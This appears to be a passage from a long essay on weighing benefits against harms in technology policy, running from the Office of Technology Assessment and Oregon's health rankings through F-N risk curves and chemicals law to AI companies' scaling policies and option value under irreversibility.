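Two Senate committees later asked OTA whether federal health programmes should use cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis to decide which treatments to support. The study ran from October 1978 to August 1980. Its 12-member advisory panel included a statistician, an ethicist, a law professor and a manager from General Electric, which made medical equipment. About 75 other people and groups reviewed drafts. The staff prepared five background volumes, one of which contained 17 short case studies of medical technologies.

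The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Implications of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Medical Technology* (1980) distinguishes cost-benefit analysis from cost-effectiveness analysis by how each measures benefits. Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on everything, so that a hospital and a dam can be compared when both need the same money. Cost-effectiveness analysis leaves health in its own units and reports, say, $50,000 per year of life saved. That avoids pricing a life, but someone still has to decide whether $50,000 is too much. It also makes different kinds of benefit hard to compare. An Office of Technology Assessment background paper gives the example of one programme that prevents many deaths but little disability and another that prevents much disability but few deaths.

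OTA's staff found that doing the analysis helped people make decisions because it made them define the problem, look for alternatives and state their assumptions. But they thought the methods had too many limitations to be the sole or main basis for a decision. A single final figure often hid value judgements and gave a "seemingly unambiguous answer" that could rest on poor data.

Respected health researchers wrote the study's case studies, yet reviewers judged more than half of the first drafts inadequate because of shaky assumptions, weak data, doubtful methods or results of little use. As part of their remedy, the staff gave analysts ten principles. Most were standard advice, such as discounting future effects and testing how much the result changes when an uncertain number changes. The ninth was to identify ethical issues, including who gets the benefits, and to put them in perspective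 alongside the rest of the analysis.

The other remedy, which OTA called "arraying", was to leave out the total. The analyst would list every important effect, quantify those that could be measured, and combine effects where that made sense. But the analyst would not calculate a total if it would push an important effect into a footnote because no one could measure it. The staff accepted addition but objected to presenting the sum of the measurable effects as the whole.

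The method is easy to try on the made-up hospital system that was considering buying software to read scans. The ratio in that example was about 5.7:1.

| Effect | Size | Who gains or loses | Strength of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier diagnosis | 8 deaths prevented | Patients whose disease the software catches | Good, if trials support it |
| Saved time | $20 million | The hospitals, and perhaps radiologists | Good |
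| Missed tumours | 1 death caused | A patient whom a radiologist would have diagnosed | Moderate |
| Leak of records | 10 percent chance of a $100 million loss in ten years | Patients | Weak: anywhere from 1 to 30 percent |
| Radiologists lose skill | Unknown | Future patients | None |

The last row counted as zero in the ratio because the analyst had no figure for it, but in the array it takes up as much room as any other row. The array also shows that the person who dies because of the software is not one of the eight people it saves, which is lost when an analyst writes "7 deaths prevented".

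The array arguably overcorrects. Loss of skill could turn out to be trivial, but giving it its own row makes it look as important as eight lives. OTA's staff acknowledged that decision-makers would have more to consider, and presented this as a drawback of keeping unmeasured effects in view. They recommended more research on the technique and did not claim that it worked.

The OTA staff thought formal analysis would help most in programmes with a fixed budget, as with the transport ministry's roads and bridge. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, had no such limit, so approving one treatment did not rule out the next. The staff also did not expect cost-benefit analysis to hold down spending by itself, though many of its advocates wanted it to.

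Oregon soon tested the method in the kind of setting that OTA had considered most suitable. The state wanted to insure more poor people under a limited budget by covering only the most worthwhile treatments. In 1990 a state commission ranked more than 1,600 combinations of illness and treatment, mainly by cost per year of healthy life gained. *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (Hadorn, 1991) compares two neighbouring entries on the list. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and gave a benefit equal to about a third of a healthy year. Surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman, cost about $4,000 and gave about 34 healthy years. Both therefore cost a little under $120 per healthy year, and tooth capping ranked slightly higher.

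Even perfect data could have produced the same result, though defenders of the method blamed the crudeness of some of Oregon's data. The money for one operation would cap about 105 teeth, and either use would produce roughly the same total of healthy years. People objected because they didn't think many small dental benefits made up for letting a woman die. In 1991 the commission replaced the ranking with one based on broad categories of care, which commissioners then adjusted by hand. The new list was more acceptable, but readers could no longer recalculate it from a formula.

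### Ten options and no choice

OTA's 1980 report ends its summary with ten options for Congress. The first three set a general policy on formal analysis, which Congress could discourage or prohibit, leave alone, or encourage without requiring. The next three would require it in Medicare coverage decisions, health planning by local agencies, and the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs and devices. The last four involve research, more studies, a strategy for collecting data, and trial projects.

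The staff chose none of these options, but their preferences are easy to guess. They wrote that adding cost-effectiveness to drug approval would create "enormous" administrative and analytical demands, and that it would be inadvisable unless Congress had changed its mind about the agency's purpose. They warned that the Medicare options might deny older and disabled people treatments that other insured people could still get. They criticised the research options much less, and noted that none of them committed Congress to anything. A senator who read the report quickly would probably have concluded that Congress should fund more research and wait.

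The staff printed their reasons for these judgements beside the options, where a supporter of cost limits could dispute them. Still, the staff could steer readers a good deal without recommending an option.

The report also described a problem with timing. Congress can influence a medical technology most easily before doctors adopt it, when its costs and effects are least certain. By the time good data exist, hospitals have bought the machines. Listing effects doesn't solve this, though a list can show which effects are still unknown. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) proposed bringing social scientists into research projects from the start, so that assessment would develop along with the technology. That might suit AI better than a 22-month study, because companies release new versions every few months.

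### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, for the first time in 40 years, and promised to begin their budget cuts with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year and, according to its director, had already cut its research programmes from nine to six in the 1994 fiscal year to save money. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on its board, persuaded the House to save a smaller version, but the final budget paid only for closing it. The office shut in September 1995, after about 750 studies.

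Critics complained that the Office of Technology Assessment was slow. Its major studies commonly took a year and a half or more, while a committee might have weeks to write a bill. Speed was a fair test, because the office had said in its early years that it should be judged mainly on timely and useful service to committees. Critics also thought that the academies, universities and other congressional agencies could do the work, and that a report with ten options and no recommendation gave a busy politician little to act on.

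The charge of partisanship had a longer history. Senator Kennedy was the office's first chairman, and some conservatives saw it as an employer for his allies. Suspicion grew in the 1980s over President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense. Carter judged a near-perfect defence so unlikely that it should not be the basis of public expectations or national policy. Pentagon officials asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it, then refused to withdraw it.

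Defenders replied that the reports were slow because so many people checked them, and that staff briefed committees long before publication. They argued that the office more than paid for itself, often citing a study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers, which they credited with saving $368 million. On partisanship, they pointed to the evenly divided board and to the letters from both parties. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argued that OTA had become more neutral over time because it had to serve committees with very different politics, and would lose one side's support if it favoured the other.

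The defenders are more convincing about bias, but Bimber's explanation also suggests why the office was easy to abolish. An agency that avoids taking sides makes few enemies, but few people urgently need it. Critics said OTA had no clear answer when it withheld a recommendation, yet called it political when it gave a clear answer about missile defence.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive the office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget left it out. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that does similar assessments. Its *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) lists harms such as water use, lost jobs and false information, and offers policy options that include leaving things as they are. The team found it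 hard to draw definitive conclusions, partly because developers don't disclose key technical details. A revived OTA would have some advantage here, because the 1972 Act gives its board the power to subpoena documents.

### Experts and citizens at the same table

A year after the closure, the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published *Understanding Risk* (1996), edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg. Federal agencies usually described a risk only at the end, when experts summarised their results for an official. The council's committee thought this was often too late, because even a perfect summary is useless if the experts have studied the wrong question. It recommended that experts and the people affected by a decision work together from the beginning to decide which harms to study, discuss the results, and do more analysis if the discussion raised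 new questions. The committee called this an analytic-deliberative process.

The choice of measure shows why affected people might want to take part in an assessment. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mining fell sharply per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand miners. The two measures diverged because each miner was producing far more coal. An official concerned with the country's energy supply would naturally choose deaths per ton, but a miner's widow would not. Analysts who list only one of these measures have taken a side, even if they never calculate a ratio.

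European parliaments, some of which took OTA as a model, chose different ways to decide what a list of effects implies. In France, members of parliament write the assessments themselves and make recommendations. Germany's parliament pays an outside research institute to run its office, and the parliamentary groups agree on the topics. The British office became known for four-page briefings, a sensible answer to the complaint about slowness.

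Denmark went furthest in involving the public. The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the mid-1980s, recruited about 15 ordinary citizens for each of its "consensus conferences". They read background material, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report. After a 1989 conference on irradiated food, parliament decided to allow irradiation only for dried spices. The Danish government ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board carried on as an independent foundation. So an assessment body can lose parliamentary support even when its panels give clear answers.

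### Where the weighing goes

Defenders of a single figure can object that nobody can check whether a legislator who reads a list and votes is weighing the items consistently. OTA's format did not solve this problem. The National Academies' *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an appendix to the 1969 panel's report, acknowledged another problem with lists, which is that politicians can't respond intelligently to an unstructured mass of issues. Someone has to arrange the items first, and whoever does so gains influence.

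Majone's *Technology Assessment in a Dialectic Key* (1977) argues that institutions affect which alternatives people consider, and that assessors should therefore expose their assumptions to systematic criticism. By that standard, a calculation with published inputs can be better than a vague list, and a list with sources and dissenting comments can be better than a calculation whose author withholds the inputs.

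An itemised table can also include a net figure. In the scan-reader example, the priced items add up to a net benefit of $82.6 million. An analyst can print that figure under the table and add that the hospitals should buy the software unless they think the loss of radiologists' skill would do more than $82.6 million of harm. Nobody needs to estimate the harm exactly, but a board member who votes against the purchase has to defend a rough claim about its size, and colleagues can ask what would make it that large.

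OTA's record suggests that lists help most when one factual item could decide the matter. In 1983 the office reported very little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Whatever people thought about theft or privacy, they had little reason to use a test that didn't work. Missile defence was different. Carter's paper dealt with whether a shield would be nearly perfect, but many supporters thought an imperfect one was worth having, or that the research would put pressure on the Soviet Union. The programme continued.

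Disputes over AI contain both kinds of question. The question of whether a safety test detects dangerous behaviour is like the one about lie detectors, and a careful answer could help a legislature. The question of how much risk to strangers is acceptable for faster medical research is closer to the dispute over missile defence. On that question, an itemised assessment would still let a legislator accept any risk for a large enough benefit, including the 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent loss in the Ruinous project.

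## The case for setting limits before weighing

A risk limit would take that choice away from the legislator. Officials would first rule out every option above the limit, then weigh benefits against harms among the rest. Suppose an AI company could release a model in three ways, and the worst outcome of each is a permanent loss of 100,000 units.

| Release plan | Benefits minus ordinary harms | Chance of the permanent loss | Net benefit |
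| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To everyone at once | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 |
| In stages | 900 | 1 in 20,000 | 895 |
| To vetted customers only | 600 | 1 in 100,000 | 599 |

An analyst who compares only net benefits chooses the release to everyone, which is 5 units better than the staged release. An official who limits the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 rules out the release to everyone and chooses the staged one. If the benefit of releasing to everyone rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, its net benefit becomes 1,900, more than double that of the staged release, but the official still chooses the staged release. Supporters of limits think a rule about catastrophe should work this way, while opponents object that it gives up 1,005 units of net benefit.

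### Betting with other people's lives

The moral argument for limits starts from consent. The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy may be wise to accept the operation. But patients risk only their own lives, and a surgeon can't operate on someone who refuses just because the odds are good. A company that builds a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on about 8 billion people and asks almost none of them.

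The philosopher John Rawls made a related objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that simply adding up gains and losses treats a whole society as if it were one person, who can sensibly put up with pain now for a larger gain later. In a society, the person who suffers may get nothing back. The objection fits the Lopsided project, where 10 people end up worse off so that 990 can gain. It fits the Ruinous project less well, because everyone shares the gain and the risk equally. The Ruinous project still faces an objection about consent, since some of the 1,000 would refuse the bet if they could.

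Taken strictly, the consent argument forbids far too much. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who haven't agreed to it, and every airline does the same to the towns it flies over. The argument therefore needs a level below which a risk is small enough to impose on others, but it doesn't supply one.

In practice, limits should also be harder to argue away. If benefits count, a company that wants approval can either lower its estimate of the risk or raise its estimate of the benefits. For transformative AI, raising the benefit estimate is easy, because nobody can disprove a forecast of cured diseases or centuries of extra life. Under Bostrom's formula, a 97 percent risk of annihilation is acceptable if the expected gain is large enough. A bigger forecast doesn't help under a limit, though that leaves the risk estimate as the only one a company can adjust to win approval.

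### A line on a graph

Reactor regulators in the 1960s usually asked whether a plant could withstand the worst accident they considered credible. The British safety engineer F. R. Farmer thought there was no clear boundary between credible and incredible accidents. In 1967 he proposed plotting accidents on a graph instead, with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and the expected frequency on the other. Designers would have to keep accidents below a sloping line on the graph, so a large release would have to be much rarer than a small one.

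Regulators of chemical plants later used a version based on deaths, which engineers call an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales go up in factors of ten. The analyst estimates the frequency and death toll of each possible accident, then finds F for each N by adding up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people. The curve falls to the right, and a plant passes if its curve stays below the regulator's line everywhere.

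For decades Dutch officials used the limit F = 0.001/N² for accidents that kill ten or more people, where F is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least N. At 100 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10 million. If a plant's tank has a yearly chance of 1 in a million of bursting and killing 100 people, the plant exceeds the limit tenfold. The owner could meet the limit by making the tank ten times less likely to burst, or by moving people away until a burst would kill no more than about 31.

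A second plant's only serious accident would kill 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, which puts the plant exactly on the line. Both plants would kill an average of one person every 10,000 years, so their harms would be identical in a benefit-to-harm ratio. The Dutch line treats them differently because it squares N, reflecting a judgment that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

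Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. The Dutch limit at 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter. But the Dutch limit was less binding, because local authorities could approve a plant that exceeded it if they explained why. British companies below their threshold must still reduce the risk until a further cut would cost grossly more than it is worth. Both countries therefore still did some weighing around the limit.

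### The asbestos ban that failed

American chemicals law comes close to a natural experiment on limits, because Congress first told regulators to balance costs when judging risk and later told them not to. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable" risk. The agency had to judge this by weighing the harm against the chemical's benefits and the economic cost of restricting it. It also had to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection.

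In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, which nobody disputed could cause cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges objected that the agency had gone straight to a ban without working out the costs and benefits of milder rules, and had not properly considered the dangers of substitutes. They also objected to the cost, which for asbestos shingles was between $72 million and $106 million per life saved by the EPA's own figures. The judges remarked that over 13 years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

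A defender of the single figure can fairly say that the court was right about shingles, since the same money would save many more lives elsewhere. But for the next 25 years, the EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the law. Ten years of evidence on asbestos had failed to pass the test, so officials had little reason to attempt a ban on a chemical they understood less well.

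Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and split the decision in two. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough to eliminate that risk. Officials consider costs when choosing between restrictions, and they can temporarily exempt critical uses that have no feasible safer substitute. Congress also deleted the requirement to choose the least burdensome rule.

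By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued rules under the new process for four solvents and for chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. This was the agency's second attempt to ban asbestos, but the rule against considering costs was not the only thing that had changed. Congress had also given the agency deadlines and new fees, which may have mattered as much. American industry had meanwhile given up most uses of asbestos, so it had less reason to fight a ban, and the EPA allowed some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to switch. A test that balances costs can block action even on a well-understood poison, as it did in 1991, but it is harder to tell from the 2024 rule how much a cost-blind test achieves on its own.

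The new law doesn't define "unreasonable" with a number either. EPA staff usually work with benchmarks for cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and companies now argue about the exposure estimates that put a chemical above or below them.

### Anthropic's promise and what replaced it

AI companies don't have failure records like those that let engineers plot a storage tank's risk on a graph. Even with such records, the Dutch line would not work for extinction. At 8 billion deaths, it allows a yearly chance of about 1 in 64 sextillion, which no test could confirm. AI companies have therefore mostly set limits on the capabilities a model may have without matching safeguards.

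Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy worked in four steps.

1. Name a dangerous ability, such as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make biological weapons.
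2. Test whether a model has it. If the company can't show that the model falls well short, it must act as if the model has the ability.
3. Apply the safeguards for that ability before release. For this example they were "ASL-3" protections, which make it harder to misuse the model or to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, use stopgaps that are just as good. Failing that, withdraw the model, and pause training of models that are equally capable or more so until the security is in place.

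None of the steps in Anthropic's policy considered benefits, so the policy was a risk limit, although it contained no probability and Anthropic decided what was acceptable. Under the policy, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous ability without equivalent ones, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

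On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise. The company would keep its ASL-3 protections whatever anyone else did, but most of the stronger safeguards it had planned for future models became recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. Anthropic has revised the text four times since, most recently in July, and the central change remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the aim as making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which is a promise to keep the benefit-to-harm ratio above one.

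Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. In that case, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

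Some limits survive, but they depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable, highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
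| Strong evidence that one rival has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic faces a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. Version 3.4 allows the company to pause in that case but doesn't require it to.

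Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone.

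His worry bears on the claim that limits are harder to argue away. The limit closed off arguments about benefits, as its supporters hoped, but the pressure moved to the measurements. According to its online record of changes, Anthropic (2026) decided on February 10, 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The company removed the limit at about the time it would have become hard to meet, but Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, so the timing doesn't prove that the company was escaping its limit.

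### If one company stops

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. Companies would all be safer if they all held back, but one company achieves little by holding back alone because the danger from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in both versions that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

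Whether the argument works depends on how rivals would react. Suppose a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster and two careless rivals add 2 points each, for a total of about 5. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than 1 point. It might do so if the rivals used the departed company's customers and revenue to move faster, or if nobody was left to show them better safeguards. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect. The argument could hold for a company at the front of the field but not for one a year behind.

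Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, accept that the problem is real, but in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have convincingly shown governments that a leading company thought the danger was serious, because pausing would have hurt the company. Williams and Freund doubt that governments would react the same way to a report in which a company says the risk is too high and then justifies the release. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs, and argue that a company that blames a lack of coordination should push harder for regulation.

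Even so, Williams and Freund came round to a fairly favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. If the promise had stayed in the policy and Anthropic had relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

Mowshowitz is much more critical. He objects that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release, and that the company both makes the safety argument and judges its strength. He accepts that every such decision comes down to weighing risks and benefits, but sees the formal determination as another step towards not letting risks stop a release. The policy's text supports him on one point. Under version 2.2, a high enough risk would have stopped a release unless Anthropic used the escape clause. Under version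 3.4, a high risk stops a release only if the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are all careful, and otherwise the company can go ahead by pointing to a large enough benefit.

### Limits that bind rivals too

If one firm's limit only moves the risk elsewhere, the natural remedy is the same limit for every firm. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, but both would do better if both cooperated. Karnofsky doubts that the label fits, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, companies are unlikely to agree on a limit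 among themselves, and governments would have to impose one.

The European Union has gone furthest in that direction. Its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories may develop or sell one of the most capable models only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". Systemic risks are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI.

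The wording of this test, like that of the 2016 chemicals law, leaves benefits out. The EPA makes the finding itself, but the European regulator leaves it to each company. The company defines acceptable risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, adds a safety margin and sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The office can challenge that reasoning, and the European Commission can impose large fines. A company could still write a lenient definition, and outsiders won't know how lenient it is until the office contests one. But Anthropic can't rewrite the European requirement by itself, the way it rewrote its own policy.

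In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if its goals were perfectly good. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future.

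This fills in the exception for catastrophic risk that Altman made in October. Evidence of safety would raise the ceiling, but a larger benefit alone would not. No level has been set yet, and the labs would need a way to measure how close they were to it. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

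A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has the advantage that every lab can calculate it. But a lab could stop at the agreed score and keep improving the model in other ways, such as training it by trial and error on difficult tasks. The limit would therefore be fairly easy to get around, and it could push labs towards that kind of training. Perplexity is also a rough guide to a model's ability, which is itself a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

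Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body could address the worry about shifting risk, at least for the countries that joined.

### Who picks the number

Defenders of a single figure also object that choosing a limit is itself a weighing, because any limit above zero accepts some risk for some benefit. Anthropic acknowledged this in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier models when it designed its safeguards.

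Supporters of limits should probably concede that setting a limit requires weighing, and argue that the weighing should be done in advance. Legislators weigh journey times against deaths when they set a speed limit, and a driver who is running late can't reopen the question. Officials who set an AI limit in advance don't know which company will reach it, whereas a company judging its own finished model has already paid to build it. This argument is only as strong as the separation between those who set the limit and those who face it. The EPA can't amend the 2016 chemicals law, which Congress wrote, but Anthropic wrote its own limit, and its board could approve a new one at any time.

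Limits can also look arbitrary. The British and Dutch figures differ by a factor of 500, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a chance of 1 in 10,001 but forbids 1 in 9,999. But the exact figure matters only when an option falls close to it. In the example of the three release plans, any limit between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 leads to the same choice.

The harder problem in AI is that nobody may be able to tell whether a model has crossed a limit. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping novices to build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single clear line that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade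 governments to act.

His example counts against a limit that applies only when someone proves danger. It counts less against version 2.2, which required the company to assume the worst if it couldn't show otherwise, and the company added the protections. The EPA had the opposite burden in 1991 and lost. Who has to prove what, and what happens if they can't, may well affect more decisions than the choice between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

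The most difficult objection is that people would die during a delay who might otherwise have been saved. Some supporters of rapid AI development hope that superintelligence could prevent most of the world's roughly 170,000 deaths a day. Suppose it would prevent all of them, and that a delay would cut the risk of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to a limit of 1 in 10,000. For 8 billion people, the lower risk means 7.2 million fewer expected deaths. About that many people die every six weeks. If we count only the deaths of people now living, enforcing the limit for longer than that would allow more deaths than it prevented.

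Supporters of limits can argue that superintelligence might prevent few deaths or take decades to do so. They can also object to comparing outcomes by the number of deaths, because humanity survives 7.2 million ordinary deaths but not extinction. To defend a long delay with this second argument, they have to show that extinction is worse than the same number of deaths occurring one at a time.

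## Harms that cannot be undone

Extinction also differs from the same number of ordinary deaths because nobody is left afterwards to change course. Smaller permanent harms have a weaker version of this effect because they remove some of people's later choices. Defenders of a single figure can reply that expected value already covers this, because a permanent loss is just a large loss. The 1969 Academy panel had complained that assessors undervalued keeping choices open, and a few years later economists used an argument about a dam to work out what the usual calculation was missing.

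### The dam in Hells Canyon

In the 1960s, power companies wanted to dam Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho. The Federal Power Commission had been comparing possible dams, but in 1967 the Supreme Court told it to also consider whether the public would be better off with none. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified at the commission's hearings.

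The calculation appears in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972). A conventional analysis put the dam's benefits at $2.9 million a year. The undammed canyon yielded about $900,000 a year in fishing and hunting, the only benefits the economists could easily price, so the dam seemed to be worth about three times as much.

Neither figure would stay the same. Engineers kept making power stations more efficient, so the dam's advantage over other sources of electricity would shrink. More people wanted wilderness, and nobody could make more of it. Flooding the canyon would be permanent, so the fair comparison was between the two uses over their whole future. Fisher and colleagues assumed that demand for visits would grow by 10 percent a year until the canyon was full after 20 years, and that the value of a visit would grow by 5 percent a year. On those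 assumptions, the undammed canyon had to yield only about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam in the long run, and it yielded 11 times that. With the other growth and discount rates they tabulated, the required sum never exceeded about $147,000.

"The Economics of Environmental Preservation", a 1972 paper on proposals to dam Hells Canyon, concludes that it can be best to forgo a development that pays today if people will soon want to reverse it and can't. Congress barred dams from the canyon in 1975.

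This calculation assumed that the future was known. Fisher and Kenneth Arrow, whose proof about combining rankings the 1969 panel had cited, then studied what changes when the future is uncertain.

### Build now or wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an irreversible project whose value will become clearer with time. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

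A project earns 10 in its first period. In the second, it has a 0.9 probability of proving sound and earning 100, and a 0.1 probability of proving harmful and losing 500. Nobody can remove the project once it exists. The expected benefits of building now are 10 + 90 = 100 and the expected harms are 50, so the ratio is 2:1 and the expected net benefit is 50.

| Plan | First period | If sound (0.9) | If harmful (0.1) | Expected net benefit |
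| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 10 | 100 | −500 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0 | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

In the last row, the planner waits and builds only if the project is sound. Waiting gives up earnings of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 50, a net gain of 40. A planner who checks only whether the benefits outweigh the harms sees a ratio of 2:1 and builds at once, without finding out that waiting was better.

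The planner in the example cares only about averages, so the result doesn't depend on any fear of risk. It is also consistent with expected value, since every figure in the last column is an expected value. A defender of the single figure can fairly say that the planner's mistake was to leave out a row, but analysts nearly always leave out that row when they calculate a benefit-to-harm ratio, because they compare the project with doing nothing. They also tend to replace the uncertain second period with its average, which is 40 here, and so overlook that someone could choose differently in the two cases.

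No fixed benefit-to-harm threshold, even one above 1:1, would reliably show when an irreversible action is the best plan. In the example, building at once becomes the best plan if first-period earnings rise above 50, where the ratio is 2.8:1. If earnings stay at 10 and the chance of harm falls instead, building at once becomes the best plan only when that chance drops below 2 percent, where the ratio is 10.8:1.

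### Putting a number on option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the example, waiting and learning yields 90, while the best plan without learning, which is to build at once, yields 50, so the option value is 40. The OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis uses this definition in its chapter *Quasi-option value*.

Arrow and Fisher would have put the figure at 50, the difference between waiting and learning (90) and waiting without learning (40). Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the 50 as a kind of tax on development, which the planner subtracts from the value of building now, also 50. That leaves 0, compared with 40 from waiting without learning. Waiting is ahead by 40 again, so both methods lead to the same decision.

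Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later argued that his measure was equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had developed for business investment. A reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, splits the business measure into the value of the information and the value of postponement alone. The example supports the reply, since the information is worth 50 and postponement alone is worth −10, which gives a business measure of 40. An analyst who confuses the two measures, or adds either of them to the 90, gets the wrong total.

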